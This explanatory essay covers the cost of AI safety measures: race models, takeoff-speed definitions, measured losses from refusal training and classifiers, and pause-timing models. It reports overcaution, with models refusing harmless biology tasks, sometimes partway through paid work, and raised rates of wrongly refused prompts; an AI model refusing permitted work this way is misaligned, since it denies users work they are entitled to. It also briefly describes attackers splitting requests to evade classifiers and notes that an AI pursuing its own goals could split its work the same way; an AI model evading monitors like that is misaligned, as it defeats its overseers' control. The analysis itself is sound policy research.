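# How takeoff speed, number of actors and capability gaps shape the case for accepting AI safety costs

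## The choice and the three things it depends on

Making an advanced AI system safer usually requires money or computing power, reduces performance, delays the system by months, or lets competitors gain ground. Researchers call this safety cost the alignment tax or safety tax. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, a short reference page on a discussion site, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI that is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend, compared with one that is not. A developer accepts this cost to lower the chance of catastrophe, meaning an outcome that ends or ruins the future for everybody, chiefly because people lose control of AI. Whether the cost is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the situation is and whether the developer can tolerate falling behind. Both depend on how fast AI moves from human level to far beyond it, how many actors have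 advanced systems, and how far ahead the leader is.

Suppose a developer is almost ready to train a new system. Its safety team puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if it trains the system now, and at 10 percent if it first does another year of safety work (the figures are illustrative). The nearest rival is eight months behind.

Most people would take the year if there were no rival. But if the developer waits, this rival will finish four months ahead of it. If the rival is no more careful than the developer would have been, the world still runs the 20 percent risk, only eight months later, and the developer has given up first place for that delay. With an eighteen-month lead, the developer could have taken the year and still finished first.

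With the same eight-month gap, the harm from coming second depends on how fast AI then advances. If AI takes twenty years to get from human level to far beyond it, a developer that comes second by four months loses some sales. If it takes six weeks, the rival finishes the whole transition before the developer starts, and may then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A quick transition also leaves less time to find and fix mistakes along the way, so the year of preparation is more valuable when the delay is also most dangerous.

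The number of rivals matters too. A developer with one rival can propose that both wait, but if it has nine, one refusal can prevent a deal, and the developer has to worry about the least careful rival.

### How fast AI moves beyond human level

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this question its usual form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): how long will it take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one? The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out his three categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed at any moment is optimization power, the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. Once AI does most of the research on itself, each improvement adds to optimization power,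 and Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff relies heavily on that feedback.

Measuring a takeoff in clock time requires choosing when it starts and ends, which is hard because an AI does not reach human level at every skill at the same time. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the usual criteria for deciding that a takeoff has happened are ambiguous. Other writers define the start and end by what AI can do. Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, in a post on how the arrival of advanced AI could go well, count from transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy) to AI that clearly outperforms humans at nearly every task. They suggest that a fast takeoff might take a year or less. Under Bostrom's scheme, a one-year takeoff is moderate, so people can agree on how long a takeoff will last and still disagree on whether to call it fast. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting framework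 the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, counts from AI able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them. He expects that to take about three years.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth. According to AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Statisticians already collect the data for this test, but output can lag behind AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually, barely affects the economy until it is close to the transformative level, and then shows up in GDP nearly all at once. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even though an engineer who had watched the technology would call it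 slow.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions, though people who share both the definition and the data still disagree a good deal.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, defines takeoff as the period from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. These endpoints are the most practical for a developer weighing a delay, because a lab could look for both in its own work. Gan, an economist, sets the period at 18 months for labs going at full speed. That figure is a scenario assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured it.

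### Who counts as an actor

Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that "the number of actors" can mean those able to build transformative AI, those that have built it, or those that have deployed it. For example, ten companies might have the chips and staff to build it, while two have built it and one has released it. The kind of actor also matters. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that private firms mostly follow profit while governments care more about the balance of international power, so an argument that persuades one may not persuade the other.

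The number of actors also depends on the level at which they are counted. Gan models three competing companies inside one country, while *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms and add that the model may also fit countries such as the United States and China. Suppose three leading labs are American and two are Chinese. There are two competitors if each government can control how fast its own firms go, and five otherwise. The sensible unit is whoever can decide to slow down and enforce that decision, and a new law or a merger can suddenly change who that is.

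Coalitions further complicate the count of actors. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the view that no project will ever dominate because the weaker ones will band together against the frontrunner. If they do band together, both the number of competitors and the frontrunner's lead change. For example, four firms that are each six months behind may become a single rival level with the frontrunner if they pool their chips and findings.

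### How far ahead the leader is

The simplest measure of a lead is the time between two actors reaching the same milestone, and Gan uses this measure. Other models express the lead in units of capability or technical knowledge. Progress is uneven, so the same lead in those units does not always correspond to the same amount of time.

Progress could be very uneven over Gan's 18-month takeoff period. AI that helps with AI research speeds the research up, so a lab at full speed needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only about 3 to cover the second. By the same equations, the first three months cover about 4 percent of the scale, so a three-month lead is a much larger capability gap at the end of the period than at the beginning.

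Today's lead is weak evidence about the lead at the critical moment, when the frontrunner has to decide whether to train a system it may not be able to control. Before then, rivals can buy, copy or steal what the leader knows, or the leader can pull away by using its own AI for research. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect asymmetries to matter more after transformative AI exists than before, since whoever has it might suddenly outclass actors that used to be its equals. Any delay by the leader also shortens its lead, unless the rival slows down too.

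The capability gap also affects bargaining. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a leader that shares part of its technology in return for restraint on the most dangerous work. Under some conditions, the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

### Hazard and equilibrium

The developer's safety team gave its estimate as a single probability, but a hazard is better suited to a choice about time. A hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred, and hazards can be added from month to month. In Gan's example the hazard stays at 1 percent a month, so the cumulative hazard over twelve months is 0.12. The matching probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because catastrophe can happen only once. For a cumulative hazard H, the probability is 1 − e^(−H). The two numbers are nearly the same when small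 and differ more as they grow. A probability of 75 percent, for example, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two kinds of AI hazard to the dangers of mountaineering. State hazard is the danger from having systems of a given capability, like the danger of each day spent at high altitude. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a stronger system, like the danger of each stretch climbed. During a pause in development, step hazard stops but state hazard continues, so the pause helps overall only if developers use the time to improve safety.

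The other notion is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out well if that team wins. The team with the highest value of capability minus precaution wins. One example has two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability, which also ranges from 0 to 1, and each team regards the other's success as no better than a disaster.

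If both teams start at full precaution, a team that trims its precaution by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. This adds only half a point of disaster risk, because the team wins only half the time. Both teams therefore have reason to keep trimming until their precaution falls to one half, where the gain and loss balance. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent and each team's expected payoff has dropped from one half to one quarter, but neither can do better by becoming more careful alone.

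### Worth it for everyone, worth it for the payer

Full precaution was worthwhile for the two teams together, but each team would have been better off dropping it. For any safety cost, we can ask both whether accepting it is worthwhile for everyone together and whether it is worthwhile for the actor who bears it.

Gan quantifies the value of one more month of delay, which is the resulting reduction in cumulative hazard, and the hurdle, which is the minimum value at which someone accepts that month. With three labs, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month under a common rule, meaning a speed limit that binds every competitor equally. For a lab choosing for itself, it is 8.3 percent, about 33 times as high. A month of delay that lowers cumulative hazard by 0.03 (3 percent) is therefore well above the hurdle under a common rule but below the hurdle for a lab choosing for itself.

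The gap has two sources. First, each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of getting its payoff sooner. That alone raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The other 7.5 percentage points or so come from the contest for commercial leadership. A head start improves a lab's odds of winning that contest, but the industry as a whole doesn't gain, because some lab wins whatever the speed.

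The 8.3 percent figure comes from an assumption, not a measurement, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. A different setting would change the figure but not the direction of the gap. Gan's total for "everyone" adds up only the labs' own payoffs and leaves out their customers and the rest of humanity. Including them would add far more harm from a catastrophe but also more benefit from getting useful AI early, so the threshold could be higher or lower than 0.25 percent.

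Even people who accept the same estimate of risk can differ on the second test. Sarma and colleagues make this point about forecasts in general, noting that a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently. A deeper dispute is about what a self-interested actor should do. The usual case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going fast whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing is not in the racer's own interest once its risks are counted, including the risk of provoking the opponent into racing too.

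Fudenberg and Koh's model produces both situations. When the risk is low relative to the profits, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops. Their paper opens with an exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If both men meant it, their firms are in the high-risk case, and each needs assurance that the other will stop more than it needs a reason to slow down.

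### Where the question came from

The idea that safety takes extra time or money gradually came to be called a tax. The EA Forum entry points to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) and a 2020 talk by Christiano. Christiano separated two responses to the tax. People can get it paid, by persuading individual actors or helping groups to coordinate, or they can reduce it, by making AI methods easier to align or advancing methods that are already easier to align. He had already challenged Bostrom on takeoff speed. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds the real thing, and that this earlier version will already transform the world.

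Armstrong and colleagues published a formal race model as a technical report in October 2013, a year before Bostrom's book, though later modellers mostly cite the 2016 version. Teams choose once and one of them wins, so the model doesn't represent time. *To regulate or not* (2019) added time by placing a number of development rounds between the start and the goal. Safe developers bear a cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones avoid the cost and move faster. However, the risk in that model falls only on the developer who takes it, so the model omits the shared danger that makes the two tests give different results.

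The same is true of a recent experiment with human subjects, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe option brought faster progress along with a private risk that could build up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The paper attributes unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not to appetite for risk alone. This is evidence about how people handle the second test when the first is absent. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, and of Gan, the danger is shared, so one catastrophe ends the payoffs of every competitor, including the careful ones.

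## What safety costs, and how the cost changes as systems improve

The developer in the opening example accepted a year of delay to make its system safe. It could instead have finished on time with a weaker system, or spent more money to build an equally capable one. Delay, weaker performance and extra spending hurt a developer in different ways, and the size of each loss changes as AI becomes more capable.

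### Weaker, dearer or later

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) sorts the losses from safety measures by the kind of competitiveness they reduce. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready about as soon. Safety training that makes a model worse at mathematics reduces its performance, a second AI that checks every answer makes the system more expensive to run, and a pause in training delays its completion.

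How much each loss matters depends on what decides the competition. Kokotajlo imagines a lab whose AI reaches a level where it rapidly becomes stronger and cheaper, enough to give the lab a decisive strategic advantage. In that scenario, a rival whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if the system takes 100 days longer to build. He also imagines a world economy that fills up with AI over several decades while nobody holds most of the power. In that case, the date a system is finished hardly matters, and the designs that spread are those with the best mix of performance and cost.

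A safety method can therefore suit one world and not the other. Kokotajlo guessed that training the best available AI to have human values would take a long time to get right but add little expense and barely reduce performance, which suits the gradual world. He thought iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI to imitate humans and then scales it up, would be ready sooner but produce a weaker and more expensive system. That might be acceptable in the rapid world, because the system only has to be strong enough to start rapid improvement, and the first project able to do that could probably raise the money.

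In a close race, delay matters most because a developer can often make up the other losses. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the losses in nearly the same way and measures lost performance as the extra computing power needed to compensate. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, its tax is 100 percent, and the developer can buy that computing power. Delay is harder to make up because many steps of safety work must be done in sequence. According to the same source, OpenAI took about nine months to do alignment training for GPT-3 and later cut this to three by reusing data and code.

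Developers can also trade one loss for another, such as accepting a weaker product to avoid a delay. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that pass requests on certain topics to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that it wanted a safe release as soon as possible, even if the filters were too broad.

Even a small financial cost can be decisive where customers switch easily. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that a company charging even 10 percent more than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run.

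### How much safety a given capability needs

A safety tax function plots the safety investment a technology needs against its capability. Safety investment and capability can be measured in the same unit, such as the total dollars or researcher-months spent so far. If developers have put $10 billion into capability and need $1 billion of safety work to keep the result safe, the tax is 10 percent.

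Some problems need to be solved only once. After engineers found error-correcting codes, they could keep using them on new communication lines at little cost. Spending on such a problem rises until somebody finds the solution and then levels off, so the safety tax shrinks as a percentage while spending on capability continues. Computer security is closer to a permanent expense, because new infrastructure keeps creating new ways to attack it. Most technologies have some of both. Error-correcting codes always use a little capacity, and many individual security holes can be fixed completely.

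Four features of the curve determine whether competitors can meet the cost, and the height of its peak probably matters most. With a peak tax of 0.1 percent, a lab that has spent $1 billion on capability needs $1 million of safety work, which it would hardly notice. With a 1000-fold tax, it needs $1 trillion, and getting anyone to pay that would take extraordinary coordination.

A sudden peak in safety costs is harder to manage than a gradual one. If one training run produces a much stronger system, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while, before anyone has hired the staff or agreed on the rules. Duration matters because people may accept a one-off sacrifice more readily than an open-ended one. The long-run level matters because anyone who drops the remaining safety work gains a small advantage every year, so competition can gradually erode it.

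Safety work takes time as well as money, and measuring it only in dollars leaves out the time. If safety researchers need three rounds of ideas, each building on the last, doubling the staff won't halve the time they need. A lab could have enough money for a 50 percent safety tax and still be unable to spend it usefully before a rival finishes.

A single curve also leaves out degrees of safety. More spending reduces risk, so each level of risk that people will tolerate has its own curve. These curves lie close together for well-understood dangers, but they may lie far apart for AI because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer may also not know which curve its spending has put it on.

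### Where the peak falls

The case for expecting safety costs to peak partway through development is that a weak system needs almost no safety work, and once a technology is mature and nothing important is left to discover, developers only have to apply known methods. In between, the systems are already dangerous and much of the safety research is unfinished, so developers have to do that research as well as apply the methods they already have.

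For AI, the peak may come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before then, people can still check much of what AI does. Well after that point, AI could do most of the safety research, and earlier solutions might carry over to new systems.

The expected rise in safety costs has some support. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that current training methods will stop working on sufficiently capable models, because people struggle to judge answers to very hard tasks. But the methods could fail in some fields well before the system as a whole is superintelligent.

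The expected fall in the cost of safety research relative to capability research is less certain. It requires AI to help safety research more than capability research, and it requires people to trust safety research done by systems whose own safety is in doubt.

Safety solutions must also carry over from one generation of AI to the next. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calculates that if safety research for each new generation costs 1 percent of that generation's development, and using aligned AI adds 1,000 percent to the cost of the research, safety research would still cost only 11 percent. That could be affordable, since the AI doing this research doesn't have to compete for customers. But if each generation carries a much higher alignment tax than the last, the costs compound.

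Safety costs might also peak several times if AI moves from one basic design to another, or never peak above their long-run level if researchers finish the safety work early. The argument that costs will peak at some point is therefore stronger than the argument for where the peak falls.

### What safety training costs in performance

Nobody can yet measure the cost of controlling a superintelligent system. Researchers have measured a narrower cost, the usefulness a model loses when its developer makes it refuse harmful requests.

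In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. They trained one, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a long chain of reasoning in one version of the training and a short, fixed thought in the other. They then gave the model three tests of mathematics and science, and 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

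| Stage of training | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the drawback was almost entirely lost performance. Another model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on a science test after the long-reasoning version of the safety training and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

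Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but later researchers have tried to avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning while the rest learns to be safe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data during the model's initial training and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that reduce performance only slightly and fit easily into their existing training.

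*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for safety and reasoning together. At each step, the algorithm computes one change to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest. This protects reasoning only approximately, because small losses can still build up over many steps.

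With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests rose from 73.35 to 73.84. An older safety method, STAR-1, reduced it to 68.70. Sun and colleagues say they have effectively eliminated the safety tax, but their other results are less favourable. After safety training, their 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 22.33 percent of harmless prompts, up from 4.67 percent before. Without extra training on harmless prompts, it refused 47.67 percent. Their largest model, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.63 to 85.29 on a broad knowledge test.

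Some of the cost had moved from reasoning to willingness to help, which an average reasoning score doesn't capture. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the alignment tax measure different things. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

### What filters cost

A developer can also add a filter without changing the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7 percent to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next version adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

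Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they reduced the computing needed to screen conversations for attacks. They first built a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation together, which caught more attacks but used about 50 percent more computing than the original. They then added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic and passes only about a tenth of it to the first one. This and other efficiency improvements cut computing by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they built the lighter classifier from calculations the main model already performs while writing, which brought the total reduction to 40-fold. In about 198,000 attempts to break the final system, testers found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. These are Anthropic's tests of its own product, but they show that the computing needed for a given level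 of protection can fall very quickly.

The protection needed can rise at the same time. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It decided that this might not be enough for Fable 5, and diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores much like Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, when the filters don't trigger, and much like Opus 4.8 when they do. The performance lost on a diverted request is therefore roughly the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

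Anthropic put diversions at under 5 percent of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, recorded them on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of about 35 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

Another testing firm, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeated the comparison in September with two older models as substitutes.

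| Model and test | With substitute answers | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.64% | 81.27% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

A company that uses AI for general office work would barely notice Fable 5's filters, while a biology laboratory could lose much of what it paid for. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 still refused many harmless biology tasks, often partway through the analysis, after the user had paid for some of the work.

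### Spending heavily on the dangerous tasks only

If a lab accepts a large safety cost on everything its AI does, a less careful rival can undercut it. If fewer than 1 percent of tasks carry catastrophic stakes, the lab can avoid most of that cost by using its most demanding safeguards only on those tasks. These safeguards might be repeated checks, or a slower model that people have examined more thoroughly.

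Suppose a lab spends $100 on running its AI, of which $1 goes on dangerous tasks. If safety measures make those tasks 20 times as expensive, the total rises to $119, an increase of 19 percent. Applying the same measures to every task would raise it to $2,000. Even measures that make tasks 100 times as expensive add only about 10 percent if they cover 0.1 percent of the spending. The increase depends on the dangerous tasks' share of spending, which will be larger than their share of the task count if they are unusually long.

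All of this depends on recognising which tasks are dangerous. *BioFirewall* (2026) recorded how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent of toxins and 6.6 percent of benign sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of toxins but also 37.6 percent of benign sequences, and Haiku 4.5 refused no toxins. These rates only roughly indicate how well the models recognise danger, because refusing a sequence is not quite the same as judging it dangerous.

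If the lab's screen had Opus 4.8's error rates, it would send about $7.30 worth of the original $100 of work to the expensive treatment, nearly all of it harmless. The extra cost would be about 139 percent instead of 19 percent, and almost a quarter of the dangerous work would still get ordinary treatment. With Sonnet 5's rates, the extra cost would exceed 700 percent. The lab could save money by putting a medium-priced check between the screen and the full treatment, as Anthropic does with its classifiers, but that check can't catch dangerous tasks the screen has missed.

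Some dangers don't show up in any single task. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and had the model put them back together. An AI pursuing its own goals might split its work across tasks in the same way. One answer is to allow dangerous actions only through a few controlled channels, much as a company lets only a few employees move money from its bank account. It is easier to control who starts a large training run than to contain a dangerous idea that could come up in any research conversation.

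Selective treatment also does little to reduce delay. If the dangerous step is training the next system, and making that step safe takes a year of preparation, all of the system's work is delayed by a year, including the 99 percent that was never dangerous.

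## When a single decision-maker should accept the cost

The developer in the opening example could lose its lead by delaying a year. Without the rival, it wouldn't face that loss, but customers would still wait a year longer for better AI, and patients would wait longer for any cures it might bring. A single decision-maker, such as a company with no competitors or a government that controls every developer, has to weigh that wait against how much the delay reduces the risk of catastrophe.

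### How danger builds up

Gan models this comparison with capability running from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. At full speed, a lab gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles the speed of progress, but stronger AI also speeds up research, so the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

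Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later danger:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research with the usual 5 percent of computing power adds about 1.03, which cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. Extra safety computing has diminishing returns. A lab that moved all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

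At full speed, the hazard of catastrophe starts below 0.5 percent a month, and three quarters of the total falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. One month at the final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan's two papers on this model are single-author preprints. Like the 18-month takeoff, their other main inputs are judgments, not measurements. These other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. It assumes, for illustration, that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the risk would drop to around 40 percent under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

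Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, then sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces exactly 40 percent. The benefit of this pause is therefore an assumption, but the model lets readers work out what that assumption implies for other pauses and other levels of risk.

### Is a year worth it?

Gan discounts the future at 0.25 percent a month, so pausing for a year reduces the value of a good outcome by about 3 percent. But the pause raises the chance of survival from 25 to 60 percent. With no rival, pausing is an easy decision because it makes the expected payoff about 2.3 times as large, even after discounting for the delay.

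The decision gets harder as the risk falls. The pause reduces cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, or by 63 percent. If it always cuts hazard by that proportion, it breaks even when 63 percent of the full-speed hazard equals 0.03, the value lost by pausing for a year. The full-speed hazard is then about 0.0475, a 4.6 percent chance of catastrophe. The break-even figure and the table below are simple arithmetic from Gan's inputs and do not appear in his papers.

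| Risk at full speed | Risk after the pause | Change in expected payoff, after the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | +133% |
| 25% | 10% | +16% |
| 10% | 3.8% | +3.7% |
| 5% | 1.9% | +0.2% |
| 2% | 0.7% | −1.7% |

Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5 to 10 percent, according to Gan, so the pause would be just about worthwhile at the typical researcher's estimate. But those estimates also cover futures in which AI advances slowly or people take more care, so the same researchers should give a higher number for the full-speed takeoff Gan models. The median also doesn't show the spread of opinion. Someone who thinks a 1 percent risk and a 30 percent risk are equally likely faces an average risk of 15.5 percent, well above the break-even point.

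The break-even point is also sensitive to the other inputs. It would rise to about 7 percent if safety research were half as productive, and to about 17 percent if the loss from waiting were 1 percent a month instead of 0.25.

A decision-maker can also extend the takeoff by more or less than a year, adding months as long as each one reduces cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percent. In Gan's baseline scenario, this lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and leaves a risk of about 6 percent.

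### When waiting makes things worse

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates the value of a short pause as

value of a month = safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of the takeoff, a month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to knowledge, and the remaining hazard is 1.386. The benefit of the month's research is the product of the two, 0.119. Pausing for that month adds only 0.002 of hazard because the first systems are not very dangerous, so the net benefit is 0.117.

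If safety research produces no knowledge, a pause only adds to cumulative hazard. A year's pause at the start would add about 0.03, and a month's pause just before the end would add about 0.6. The best policy in that case is to go at full speed however high the risk is, so high risk alone does not justify delay.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also separate state hazard from step hazard in a 2026 paper, which Gan cites. In Gan's version, a lab with no safety knowledge that moves at half speed spends twice as long at each level of capability, so its total state hazard doubles while its total step hazard stays the same. If each would have been 0.2 at full speed, their sum rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Slowing down is useful only if the knowledge gained outweighs the added hazard.

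The risk that remains after a pause therefore depends heavily on how the lab uses its computing power during it. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start leaves a 40 percent risk if safety research continues at its usual rate. If the lab moves its capability computing into safety research, the risk falls to 15 percent. If it gives all its computing power to customers, the same formula gives a risk of about 57 percent. All three pauses delay progress by a year.

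### Early or late

Under Gan's main assumptions, a pause with ordinary safety research is worth less the later it comes in the takeoff, and its value turns negative just before month 16. By then the existing system is already dangerous, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with the safety work. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a late pause. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress before the easier problems run out. He advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely.

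Gan tests how much this changes the answer. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, starting the 12-month pause immediately is still best. If half of early safety knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best start moves to about month 2, with almost no gain. When he assumes both, the best start is month 9, but choosing that date lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

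That result relies on his assumption that half the full-speed hazard is state hazard. If most of the danger comes from training each new system, standing still late in the takeoff adds much less risk. A lab might also be able to reduce the risk of standing still by withdrawing a dangerous system from use, as the AI Futures Project recommends when a company catches its AI doing something clearly misaligned. Gan's model doesn't include this option. In the model, state hazard depends on how capable the lab's best system is, and switching that system off does not reduce it.

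### Promising both safety and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the hazard will never exceed some ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. It would have to make these promises before knowing how productive safety research will be.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works through an example with a risk ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The full reduction therefore takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both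 the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan proposes that the lab learn first and then develop. The lab spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original capability path a year late using one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, an 8 percent risk of catastrophe remains.

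Customers get nothing for 30 months, and Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could be confident that safety research was as productive as he assumes, 7.5 months of initial learning would be enough, and the loss would fall to 4.1 percent. Evidence of that productivity would therefore be valuable even before the research made any system safer, because the government could ask for a shorter delay.

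### What the benefits are worth

Gan's 3 percent a year is a financial discount rate. A government might instead ask how much better people's lives would be with advanced AI. The economist Charles Jones does this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction.

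The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, growth stays attractive for a long time, and the planner may accept considerable risk for it. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, all future doublings together are worth only as much as the most recent one, while extinction would still destroy everything people already have. A rich society with those preferences should stop much sooner.

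Jones finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because an extra year of healthy life doesn't lose its value the way extra income does.

Bostrom goes further and considers only people alive now. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

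The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. It says nothing about whether to launch now or next year, which is the decision a developer considering a delay actually faces. For that, Bostrom adds safety progress. These are some of the best waiting times in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
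|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

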